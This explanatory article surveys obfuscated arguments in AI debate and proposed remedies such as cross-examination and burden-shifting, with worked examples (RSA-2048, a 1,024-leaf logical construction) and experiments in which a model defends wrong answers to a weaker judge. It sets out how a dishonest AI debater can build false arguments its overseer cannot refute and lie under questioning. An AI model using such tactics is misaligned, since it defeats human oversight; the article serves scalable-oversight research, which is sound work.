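# Burden-shifting and other proposed remedies for obfuscated arguments in AI debate

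## Why some false arguments cannot be refuted in a debate

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people find too hard to judge unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, usually a human, whose verdict serves as the training reward. The method works only if true answers tend to win. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI described a kind of argument that breaks this condition, which they called an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither can say which step is wrong, so the debater defending the true answer cannot show the judge an error. Proposed remedies mostly change the rules of the debate. Some shift the burden, so that an argument nobody can check counts against the debater who made it (the proponent) instead of standing until the other debater (the objector) refutes it.

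### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original game. Two debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. The debaters learn by competing against copies of themselves (self-play), which also keeps the two sides about equally strong. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

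The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, debaters who lie will lose, and training should eliminate lying. To test the claim, researchers usually assign an honest debater to defend the correct answer and a dishonest debater to defend a wrong one. If the honest debater can beat every dishonest debater, honesty is the best strategy in the game.

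A judge with limited time cannot read a very long argument, so the debate has to follow one thread of it. In a recursive debate, the proponent splits a claim into subclaims that together imply it, and the objector chooses which subclaim to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed subclaim until they reach a leaf, a subclaim small enough for the judge to decide directly. Whoever is right about the leaf wins the debate.

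*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's 2019 research on debate, gives a toy example. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, though there are only eight, and splits the total into five primes up to 10 and four above it. The honest debater disputes the five, since there are only four. The dishonest debater must now place the extra prime somewhere, and claims that there are two primes from 6 to 10. The judge sees that 7 is the only prime in that range and rules for the honest debater without having counted the primes up to 20.

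If every split cuts a claim in half, ten splits reduce an argument of 1,024 steps to a single step, and an argument twice as long needs only one more split. But the objector has to choose the false half every time, which is easy in the toy example because the honest debater can count the primes in any of the ranges.

### Why the early results assumed unlimited debaters

The first theoretical results gave the honest debater this ability by assumption. They are statements about complexity classes, which sort yes-or-no questions by the resources needed to answer them or to check an answer. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and theorists treat it as a rough stand-in for "feasible". Five classes matter here, and each contains the ones before it:

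- P: questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time.
- NP: questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- MA: the same as NP, except that the checker may toss coins and has a small chance of error.
- PSPACE: questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP: questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof itself may be exponentially long.

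To work out which questions debate could settle, Irving and his co-authors replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm. This judge can answer questions in P alone, and questions in NP when one AI system supplies a proof. With two debaters, the judge's verdict answers whether Alice can make a statement that leads the judge to say yes whatever Bob replies. Each further exchange adds another choice of statement for Alice and another reply from Bob that she must be able to withstand, and with a polynomial number of exchanges debate can answer any question in PSPACE. Barnes and her colleagues later added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent that has no access to anything said since it was saved. In theory, this extends debate to NEXP.

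Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so that any failure to settle a question must be due to the weakness of the supervision. Nobody expected real systems to have such power. In *Debate update*, the 2020 post that described obfuscated arguments, Barnes and Christiano recall the hope that trained systems would have compact ways of representing a problem and could use them to navigate an argument far too large to write out.

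Counting primes over a larger range shows why the assumption of unlimited computing power matters. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2 to the power 200, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob wins by naming that half and repeating the process. But Bob needs the true count for a half to do this, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take on the order of 2 to the power 100 steps, or about a million trillion trillion. Without unlimited computing power, he can only guess which half is false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as a serious obstacle for debaters with limited computing power, since finding the flawed subclaim may take much more computation than producing the subclaims did.

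### What an obfuscated argument is

In the prime-counting case, a limited Bob may not know that Alice's total is wrong. An obfuscated argument is more troubling because the honest debater knows the conclusion is false, having reached the right answer another way. By Barnes and Christiano's definition, a small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid, the argument is so large that anyone checking steps at random is unlikely to find a flaw, and neither debater knows where the flaws are. The honest debater's best reply to any particular step is that it has a small chance of being wrong. For the argument to count as obfuscated, the honest debater must also be unable to persuade the judge that an opponent should be able to find the flaw in a flawed argument of this kind. Otherwise, the judge could draw a conclusion from the failure to find one.

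Their first illustration comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a published number, 2,048 bits long, which is the product of two large primes that nobody has been able to find. The question for debate is whether it has any prime factors (other than itself, in case it is prime). The honest debater runs a primality test, a quick procedure that can show a number to be composite without finding its factors, and supports the result with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it, so there are none at all. One of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which. A debater who always could would be able to keep halving the range until only a factor remained, and would have factored RSA-2048. (For this to work the search has to stop at the number's square root. The larger of the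 two primes always lies above that point, and would give the second claim away.)

If the honest debater objects that some step in a false argument is wrong but that it is impossible to say which, the dishonest debater can make the same objection to the honest proof. As the debaters examine each argument in more detail, they reach a step that one side calls correct and the other calls very probably correct.

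No one has factored the number yet. The largest RSA challenge number factored so far is RSA-260, which is far smaller at 862 bits (Cook, *New RSA number factored*). In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet but did not break 2,048-bit RSA, according to a Financial Times report summarised in bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

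Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would make a real debate fail, because the two arguments look too different. An honest debater might well convince the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake is good evidence for the proof but poor evidence for the factoring argument. The judge could then learn to distrust arguments like the factoring one. Barnes and Christiano offered the example as a simplification, and said that the obfuscated arguments they met in practice, in debates about physics problems, were harder to tell from honest ones. They also pointed out that mathematicians have sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years.

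### One false step in 1,024

The same post contains a construction in formal logic that removes the visible difference. To establish a false statement F, the dishonest debater picks an unrelated statement A that, as far as anyone in the debate can tell, is 50% likely to be true. The debater then claims both A and "A implies F", which together imply F. In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, "A implies F" is false if A is true, and otherwise A itself is false. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, but nobody knows which.

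Each claim now needs its own support. For the claim A, the debater picks another even-odds statement B and asserts "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". For "A implies F", the debater picks C and does the same. The argument now has four leaves, and which one is false depends on facts that neither debater knows.

| Facts unknown to the debaters | The one false leaf |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | B implies A |
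| A false, B false | (B implies A) implies A |
| A true, C true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A true, C false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

Each row has a probability of one in four. The second split takes a more awkward form because, if the debater had supported A with the plain pair "B" and "B implies A", B might have been false even where A was true, giving the honest debater a second error to find. In the form used here, a true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim into one true and one false. Each round therefore doubles the number of leaves but keeps the number of false ones at one. Ten rounds, counting the first, give 1,024 leaves, only one of which is false.

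The honest debater knows that F is false and can follow every logical step, but can say only that any given leaf has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong. If the honest debater chooses halves at random in a recursive debate, they will reach the false leaf in one of every 1,024 debates on average. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues were using in 2019, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, so the dishonest debater would win the other 1,023.

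A true argument of the same size also has 1,024 leaves, but all of them are correct and its conclusion is true. Here the honest debater is the proponent, and the dishonest debater objects that there is a mistake somewhere but that it is impossible to say where. A judge who checks ten leaves of the true argument will find them all correct, but the same will happen 99 times out of 100 with the false argument. The debaters' statements don't help the judge tell the two arguments apart either, because in both cases one debater calls the argument sound and the other says each leaf has about a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

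A patient judge could read all 1,024 leaves, but the example is small only to keep the arithmetic simple. Forty rounds of splitting would give more than a trillion. The trick also works without formal logic. Barnes and Christiano describe a version for ordinary language, in which the debater repeatedly supports the answer with a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected a stock of substantial false claims to build on, and doesn't need to know which.

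### Four tests for a remedy

Any proposed rule change has to handle both of these arguments, and it is easy to handle one at the expense of the other. The two standard requirements are completeness, which means that an honest debater with a true answer can win, and soundness, which means that a debater with a false answer can be beaten. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) quantifies them by requiring the judge to accept a true claim with a probability above one half and a false claim with a probability below one half, whatever the dishonest side does. A judge who believes every argument until someone refutes it will accept the true 1,024-step argument, but will fail on soundness by accepting the false one almost every time as well. A judge who rejects every argument that is too long to check will reject both, and so fail on completeness.

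Checking all 1,024 leaves would satisfy both requirements, so any assessment of a remedy must also consider how much work it requires. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, measures this separately for the AI systems and the human judge. It counts how much more the systems must compute than they would need to solve the problem directly, and how many questions the judge must answer. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so a method that reduces the judge's work may be worthwhile even if the debaters must compute more. Repeating the debate doesn't avoid this work. If the honest debater picks halves at random and the debate runs 1,024 times, the chance of reaching the false leaf at least once is about 63%, but the judge will have ruled on as many leaves as the argument contains. The honest debater's work also matters because the rules must make honesty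 the better strategy for systems that could actually exist. They fail to do so if lying takes little computation but refuting the lie requires factoring a 2,048-bit number.

The last test is range, the set of questions whose true answers a debate can establish under the new rules. It is the easiest test to overlook, because a completeness theorem covers only the questions that meet its conditions. A rule can pass the first three tests and still have a narrow range. Suppose the rules limited every argument to ten steps. The judge could read every step, so no false argument would get through, the debaters would have little to do, and an honest debater with a ten-step proof would always win. But if the only human-readable argument for a true answer took 1,024 steps, no debate under this rule could establish that answer. Debate was originally attractive because of its range, and Barnes and Christiano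 already thought that this range shrank from PSPACE to MA when the debaters had limited power.

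## Cross-examination, and why it cannot reveal a flaw the debater does not know

Before Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI identified obfuscated arguments, they were struggling with dishonest debaters who used vague words in debates about physics problems, then gave those words whatever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack. They responded with cross-examination, a rule that lets a debater question a version of the opponent from earlier in the debate. They reported that it seemed to help in practice, so it is a natural remedy to try on obfuscated arguments too.

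### How the rule works

In these debates, each debater had only 250 characters to give the judge a claim and its two to four supporting claims, which is too little to define an unfamiliar concept precisely. The judge could not rule against a debater just for being ambiguous, because honest debaters had to be equally brief.

In *Debate and Imitative Generalization*, a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said she had originally wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. The list would have been impossibly long because an opponent could ask about anything. The alternative, which came out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss, was to define a statement's meaning as whatever its author would have said if asked immediately after making it.

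AI systems make this practical. The experimenters save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. Later, the opponent can choose any earlier statement and ask the copy that made it a question of up to 200 characters. The copy does not know what has happened since, including which part of the argument the opponent went on to dispute. The judge does not see the questioning, but the questioner can then quote an exchange in the debate in place of an argument. The questioner may also repeat a question, perhaps ten times, and choose which answer to show. Copies of a language model are easy to make because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their paper on doubly-efficient debate, it is enough to query the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a version in which the opponent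 must commit to whether a proposition is true or false, and the answer carries over into the main debate.

A contradiction can decide the debate because Barnes and colleagues told the judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A debater caught lying should therefore lose.

### Pinning down an iceberg

In one of the physics problems, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the tub overflows.

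"The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, or only the ice. The ice alone displaces more water once the air has gone, but this doesn't make the tub overflow, because the air has stopped displacing any. The opponent would say the word meant only the ice if the honest debater disputed that displacement increased, and the ice and the air if the honest debater disputed that the water would spill over. Explaining this switch to the judge in a few words was difficult and did not work reliably.

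In cross-examination, the honest debater asks the saved copy which meaning it intended. The copy cannot tell which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot pick the convenient answer. If it usually answers that it meant only the ice, the honest debater attacks the last step, since a larger displacement by the ice does not imply a larger displacement overall. If it usually includes the air, the honest debater attacks the first step, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the answers vary, the honest debater quotes two that conflict. If the copy won't answer, or rejects both meanings, the honest debater rephrases the question and then quotes the evasions. Barnes and colleagues were hopeful about this last case but thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

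Each definite answer gives the argument a definite flaw. The honest debater, who understands how icebergs float, then knows where the flaw is.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

The same trick makes debate more powerful in theory. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation with 2^n steps, and each intermediate state of the computer is too large for the judge to read. In an ordinary recursive debate, the dishonest debater gives a necessarily vague description of the state at the midpoint, and the honest debater picks a half to dispute. After a couple of rounds, exponentially many readings of the midpoint may fit what came before it and exponentially many may fit what comes after, although no reading fits both, so the honest debater can't tell which half to dispute.

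Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask a copy of its opponent, saved at the start of the debate, for a single bit of any state, such as the fifth bit of the state at step one million. If the copy has a usual answer for every such bit, those answers form a complete record of the computation, fixed in advance though never written down. The record ends in a wrong result, so it must contain a wrong step. Because the debaters are copies of each other, the honest debater can predict the whole record, find the wrong step and steer the debate to it. The judge then reads only the few bits involved in that step. If the dishonest debater changes one of them to hide the error, the honest debater puts the same question to fresh copies until one gives the original answer, then shows the judge the contradiction.

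This is roughly how debate reaches NEXP, whose problems can have exponentially long proofs. Through its copies, the proponent commits to a proof too long to write out, and the judge reads a few bits of it. Cross-examination only keeps this proof from changing. The honest debater still has to find a wrong step in it, and the theory assumes the debater has unlimited computing power to do so.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-examination" in a newer sense, for a debate in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a step that is wrong. If the computation has 1,024 steps, the judge reads only 13 bits: ten for the address of the disputed step and three for its output and two inputs. For about a trillion steps, the judge reads 43. The judge can read so little because the honest debater supplies the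 address, and the model assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. An honest debater with limited computing power cannot supply the address of the flaw in an obfuscated argument of that size.

### Questioning a debater about an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano say that their debate rules, including cross-examination, do not solve the problem. One of the early physics debates shows why. Barnes argued both sides of whether water would squirt equally far from two pipes. She was confident that it had to if there was no friction, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used the Bernoulli principle (that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake.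 Cross-examination gives a debater access to the opponent's thinking, but Barnes already had complete access because she was playing both sides, and she still could not identify the flaw.

The RSA-2048 argument, that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it, stands up to questioning in the same way. The honest debater asks a saved copy for the exact value of X, and the copy gives it. The copy says that X itself is not a factor, which one division confirms, and that "factor" does not include RSA-2048 itself. It also stands by both claims. The dishonest debater has no reason to change these answers depending on which claim is in dispute, so repeating the questions produces no contradictions.

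The honest debater now knows precisely what the two claims mean, but still knows only that one of them is false. In the iceberg debate, the copy's answer showed which claim was false. Here, which claim is false depends on where the factors lie, and the copy knows no more about this than the questioner does. Asking why there is no factor below X produces another number, Y, and two narrower claims. If the claim about X was false, at least one of the narrower claims is false too.

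Questioning the copy about the false 1,024-step argument does not reveal the flaw. The copy can say exactly what the unrelated statements A, B and C are, affirm all 1,024 leaves, and affirm that together they imply the false conclusion F. These answers prevent the opponent from reinterpreting a leaf later, which would help if the honest debater reached the false leaf, but they do not make the debater more likely to reach it.

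Cross-examination may even make the honest debater look worse. Suppose the dishonest debater questions a copy of the honest one and demands "true" or "false" for each leaf, as in the Google DeepMind version. Each leaf is almost certainly true, so the honest debater's best answer is "true" every time. Yet the honest debater denies F, which the leaves jointly imply. These answers look contradictory, while the dishonest debater's answers are consistent. Philosophers call a version of this the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in a book but still expects the book to contain a mistake. The honest debater could avoid the apparent contradiction by calling one leaf false, but would almost certainly pick the wrong one.

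A dishonest debater who attacks the true 1,024-step argument must also either affirm every leaf while denying the conclusion or deny a leaf that the judge will find correct. If the judge penalises objectors for either answer, the false argument will almost always succeed along with the true one. If the judge does not penalise them, their answers don't help the judge tell the two arguments apart.

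Courtroom cross-examination can succeed without finding an error. DeBenedetto and Peruzzi (2026) argue in the journal *Synthese* that its main goal is to defeat a witness's testimony with higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about whether to trust the testimony. An honest debater could try to discredit the opponent in the same way, but this works on a witness because the court relies on the witness's word, whereas a recursive debate is meant to let the judge reach a verdict by checking a leaf. The debaters are also copies of one model, so evidence that the model is generally unreliable counts against both.

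### Asking about origins, confidence and belief

Some questions would expose the dishonest debater if the copy answered them truthfully, such as how the 1,024-step argument came about. The debater kept adding unrelated statements until nobody could find the error. But the copy comes from a debater that is trying to win, so it can lie. If the debater settles on a false account before making the argument, every copy will repeat it, and the judge has little means of checking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites earlier findings that a model's written reasoning can omit factors that biased its answer, and concludes that nobody can rely on an explanation to show how the model reached the answer.

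Even if a debater truthfully explained why it believes its answer, a mismatch between that reasoning and its argument would not be enough to identify the argument as obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano note that honest arguments also often differ from the reasoning behind a belief. An expert may reach an answer through intuition or a shortcut, then have to build a much longer argument for a judge who has no reason to trust either. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident about far more questions than they could settle in a reasonable time with an argument a layperson can check at every step.

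AI systems may have the same difficulty. In the interview with Filan, Barnes gave the example of a model that uses a rule of thumb because it worked well throughout training. The model could truthfully give that as its reason, but it would have no record of how well the rule had worked on which examples, so it could not defend that claim in a debate either. A judge who rejected every argument constructed after the fact would reject the false 1,024-step argument, but also the argument for any true answer that the model first reached by intuition. Debate would then work only for questions where the model's own reasons are already steps that a person can follow.

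Asking a debater how confident they are in each step helps only when their doubt is uneven. If they are 99% sure of most steps and 60% sure of one, the honest debater knows where to look. In the false 1,024-step argument, the doubt is spread evenly, so candid answers don't single out any leaf. Honest arguments may not look any better. Barnes and Christiano give one from the physics debates that already had around 30 parts when it was less than half expanded. At the leaf where the debaters disagreed most, one was about 100% confident and the other 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure about a leaf to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

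It would be better for the judge to ask whether the debater believes its own conclusion. By definition, neither debater believes the conclusion of an obfuscated argument, so a trustworthy "no" would let the judge reject the argument without finding the flaw. But a debater that is trying to win will say yes. The judge could instead question a copy that does not yet know which side it will defend. That copy has no position to protect, but questioning it amounts to asking the model the original question, and if the judge could trust the answer, the debate would be unnecessary.

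The debater's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing its output, might show what it believes even if it says something else. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a debate in which each side can inspect earlier copies of the other with transparency tools, and can win by presenting evidence of deception. These tools could achieve more than questioning. If they reliably showed that the dishonest debater believes F is false, the judge could reject the false 1,024-step argument and still accept the true one.

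The tools would not find the false leaf, however, because neither debater knows where it is. Barnes's explanation of cross-examination already assumes that the debaters share activations, which is partly why the honest one can predict the other's answers. The judge would gain independent evidence of something the honest debater already knew, and the verdict would then rest on the tools. Researchers could test them on questions with known answers, but would have to trust them on questions that people can't check, and with debaters that have an incentive to hide what they believe. If the tools were reliable under those conditions, the judge could use them to read the model's answer directly, without a debate.

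### Unstable training and trick questions

Cross-examination has difficulties even when ambiguity is the only problem. Self-play training ideally reaches an equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Barnes and colleagues suspected that debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium. A dishonest debater needs its own copies to give matching answers, but it also benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same model.

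They illustrate this with a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, and they cannot agree on one in secret. In the ordinary game, the equilibrium is to choose at random, but teammates who did that independently would fail to match two times out of three. If they used some method to coordinate, their opponents would know it and could choose the move that beats theirs. Barnes and her co-authors thought this could produce strange or unstable behaviour in training. If it did, the NEXP result would be less useful in practice, since it describes perfect play that training might never reach.

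Dishonest debaters can also turn the rule against honest ones. Human debaters can't be copied, so the same write-up proposes teams of two, in which a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate stands in for the saved copy. One commenter suggested that a team should lose if its members gave different answers to a yes-or-no question, but then noted that the opponent could ask something so abstruse and irrelevant that two honest teammates might well disagree, like a more sophisticated version of the question about a tree falling in the forest.

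The same tactic can be used against AI copies, because the questioner may ask repeatedly and show the judge the worst answer. If an honest copy gives a stray answer one time in ten, asking ten times gives a 65% chance of getting at least one. The judge could disregard contradictions on irrelevant points, but dishonest debaters would then call their own contradictions irrelevant. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study of debates between people, notes that a judge can't always settle whether a debater has lied.

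### Judges who question AI advisers

Judges can also ask the questions themselves. In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong and responds to the judge's questions. Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which human and AI judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In the experiments with people, judges made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

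Their own simulations use AI models as both adviser and judge. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the correct answers to 198 difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark, with instructions to defend wrong ones. A smaller model, Haiku 4.5, could question it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6%). It accepted 18 (9%) when Sonnet was also told that the judge was a smaller model and that it should maintain a convincing defence, though a difference this small could be chance.

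The results were worse on 513 harder questions from another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, which Sonnet simply tried to answer. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's false initial answers unchanged, but only 25% of the true ones. A stronger pair of models did better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 37% of the false answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 74% of the true ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. Haiku's position here was closer to that of a judge facing an obfuscated argument than it was in the first test, where Sonnet defended answers it had been told were wrong and Haiku could usually find grounds for rejecting them.

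The same paper's theory explains why asking questions is not enough. A question counts as evidence only if it leads to a check with a known chance of exposing an error, however the AI system answers. Requests for clarification can guide later checks but aren't evidence themselves. For example, if a conference schedule breaks at least one of its n requirements, an organiser who checks one at random has at least a 1/n chance of finding a conflict. In the false 1,024-step argument, the judge would have to check 973 different leaves to bring the chance of missing the flaw below 5%. Cross-examination can stop the dishonest debater from changing what those leaves mean, but it doesn't reduce the number the judge has to check.

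## Letting a debater object that an argument is too complex to check

Under Barnes and colleagues' 2019 rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it. Burden-shifting reverses this default. A debater who cannot name the faulty step may instead object that the argument is too complex for anyone to find a flaw in it. The argument then counts against its proponent unless the proponent can give the judge a reason to trust it.

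### The default in the 2019 rules

In each round under the 2019 rules, both debaters gave a short argument and could then raise any number of objections to the other's, within a total of 250 characters. An objection could concern a particular claim or how the claims fitted together. The proponent could cede an objection, which added it to the argument, or challenge it, in which case it might become the subject of the next round. If no challenged objections remained, the judge decided immediately, and had to assume that any ceded objection would probably have succeeded and that no other claim had an obvious good objection.

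Under the last assumption, a debater's failure to object counts as evidence. Barnes and colleagues were already fairly sure that this assumption was wrong, because debaters choose their objections strategically. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection that gives them a better chance, so what they object to depends partly on how badly they are doing.

Neither kind of objection works against an obfuscated argument. In the false 1,024-step argument, an objection to any particular leaf is almost certainly mistaken. An objection to how the claims fit together also fails, because the claims at every split do imply the claim they support. The honest debater believes that one of the leaves is false, but the rules gave no credit for saying so.

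The debate about water squirting from two pipes, in which Barnes played both sides, shows that an honest debater can have a good reason to reject an argument without being able to identify a false step in it, as the default required. Her perpetual motion argument showed that the jets could be unequal only if friction or something else caused a loss of energy, so any correct argument for unequal jets had to mention such a loss. The dishonest side relied on the Bernoulli principle, which applies only when no energy is lost, so its argument could not show that the jets were unequal, whichever step was wrong.

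### What a burden-shifting rule has to specify

The judge does not know which debater is honest, so both must have the right to object. They must also be able to object to the argument as a whole, before choosing a branch. If an honest debater first chooses half of the remaining steps at random six times, the false 1,024-step argument shrinks to 16 steps. The judge can easily read those, but there is only a 1 in 64 chance that they include the false step.

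Deciding what the objector must show is harder. As Barnes told Filan, either debater can always claim that there is a flaw they cannot find. If that claim were enough, the judge would learn nothing from the objection. The rule could require an independent reason to think the conclusion is false, like the one about perpetual motion. It could also require evidence that an error in the argument would be hard to find, or that the proponent cannot check the argument either.

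The proponent could meet the burden with a shorter argument that the judge can read in full. Failing that, they could invite the judge to check some of the steps, or try to show that a competent opponent would have found any flaw.

If neither side succeeds, the simplest rule is that the proponent loses. But in the 2019 format, both debaters are proponents because each argues for their own answer. If both arguments are too complex to check, the winner would be whoever's objection the judge happened to consider first. The judge could instead disregard both arguments and decide on whatever remains, or leave the question unsettled, which is a different remedy. All of these outcomes protect the judge from false arguments but could also keep true ones from winning. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) accept a similar tradeoff in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a protocol in which one AI system splits up a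 claim and the other assigns probabilities to the parts. Their results assume that arguments do not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities, an assumption they describe as necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

Competitive debate between people already puts a burden of proof on one side. In American policy debate, the affirmative team must prove its proposition and in return gets the last speech, according to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former school debater. Another former competitor, who now works on AI debate, doubted that the comparison helps much. Human debaters must make their whole argument in their opening speeches, while AI debate theory is mostly about exploring arguments that are often too large to write out. A human judge can therefore decide whether the case they heard meets the burden, whereas the judge of a recursive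 debate has heard only one branch of the case.

### How little a few checks can establish

The proponent's easiest reply is to invite the judge to check some steps. Suppose the judge thinks the 1,024-step argument in front of them is equally likely to be the true one or the false one, and checks ten steps at random. The true argument always passes, and the false one passes about 99% of the time. In 1,000 debates with each argument, 1,000 true arguments and about 990 false ones would pass. A judge who sees the argument pass should therefore be about 50.2% confident in it, up from 50%.

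| Leaves checked | Chance that the false argument passes | Judge's confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 90.2% | 52.6% |
| 512 | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 911 | 11.0% | 90.1% |

These figures assume that the judge never misjudges a leaf. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true leaves, ten checks would produce at least one false alarm in about 10% of debates, whether or not the argument was false. The checks would find the real flaw in only 1% of debates with a false argument, so a rejection would be almost no evidence that the argument was false.

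Spot checks work better when a conclusion can survive a few errors. If misleading the judge required 100 false leaves, ten checks would find at least one of them about 64% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably expose a flaw if the argument were false, either because the argument is small or because it could not fail without many flaws. A proponent whose argument meets neither condition has to persuade the judge in some other way.

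### A second debate about whether anyone can check the argument

A reader commenting on Barnes and Christiano's 2020 post proposed that the honest debater should respond to an obfuscated argument by starting a debate about whether it is obfuscated. The 2020 rules already allowed something similar. Instead of disputing one of the claims in a round, a debater could dispute which answer the claims together supported. This was a defence against claims that were individually true but jointly misleading. Barnes also told Filan that debaters could argue about whether a claim relied on a dubious persuasive strategy.

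A second debate might well have rescued the honest side in the Bernoulli case. The objector would say that the argument assumes no energy is lost, and that unequal jets would then allow perpetual motion. A judge who knows little physics could probably follow that.

Barnes agreed that such a debate was the obvious next step but worried that the grounds for suspicion would often be hard to defend. An expert who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another is cleaner, but be unable to explain why. An obfuscated argument succeeds if the expert can't explain to the judge what looks wrong, even if the expert isn't fooled.

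She gave Filan an example from mechanics, where she might find an argument fishy because arguments about energy are generally simpler than arguments about forces. In quantum physics, a judge like her would have no idea which approaches were reasonable. The opponent can also say that, in its experience, forces have worked better. To settle that, the judge would have to go back through the problems the debaters had learned from.

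Barnes hoped that a separate method, imitative generalisation, might eventually supply this missing evidence. Researchers would search for written guidance that people find plausible in advance and that fits the training data, such as advice on which approaches suit which physics problems. The judge could then consult the guidance instead of taking a debater's word. But in 2021 Barnes said that no version she had in mind seemed likely to work in practice. The guidance would have to be about as easy to optimise as a large neural network and still be understandable to people.

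The second debate could run into the same problem. Defending the claim that nobody could find a flaw in an argument may itself take a long argument, and the opponent can then object that the new argument is too complex to check. The procedure helps only where it is easier to judge whether people can check an argument than to judge its conclusion.

The formal version of the false 1,024-step argument might fail this test, since its supporting statements are unrelated to the conclusion and a judge could learn to recognise the trick. But in Barnes and Christiano's method for ordinary language, the dishonest debater chooses subclaims that are relevant to the question and sound like something an honest debater would say.

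### Signs that an argument might hide an error

The most obvious sign, length, does not distinguish the two 1,024-step arguments, and real honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano published part of an honest argument about icebergs that had more than 20 claims, although only one branch had reached a leaf. They thought its author would probably have lost if the debate had gone to one particular claim, because the author had not considered which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it. The honest debater would have had to go back and rebuild that part of the argument. A judge who distrusted long or untidy arguments would have distrusted this one.

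Dependence on every step is a better reason for suspicion. If each of 1,024 steps independently had a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong, all of them would be right only about 37% of the time. A judge could be 90% confident in the whole argument only if the chance of error at each step were about 1 in 9,700 or lower, and few judges can be that sure of anything they read about an unfamiliar subject. Li and colleagues turn this dependence into an objection that a debater can calculate. They think people should be very suspicious of arguments that are this fragile and also rely on fuzzy human judgement at each step. But mathematical proofs and the true 1,024-step argument also depend on every step, so a judge who upheld the objection on this ground alone would have to reject them too.

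A mismatch between the argument and the debater's real reasoning is no more reliable a sign, since honest arguments often show it too. It matters more whether the debaters understand the argument well enough to notice a mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano distinguish two cases. In the first, the only argument that people can follow is so unwieldy that the model could not find an error in it. In the second, that argument fits the model's own concepts well enough that the model would find an error if there were one. The argument deserves trust in the second case, but the debater still has to convince the judge that the second case applies.

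### Whether the opponent would have found a flaw

This last sign could be much more informative than the others. If the opponent would find a flaw in a false argument 90% of the time, its failure to produce one should raise the judge's confidence from 50% to about 91%, by the same arithmetic as for the spot checks. The judge would have to check about 920 of the 1,024 leaves to learn as much.

Letting a debater object that an argument is too complex to check works for the question of whether RSA-2048 has prime factors. An opponent's silence supports the primality proof but not the factoring argument, because the proof is fairly short and the debaters know enough mathematics to check its lemmas, while nobody can factor the number.

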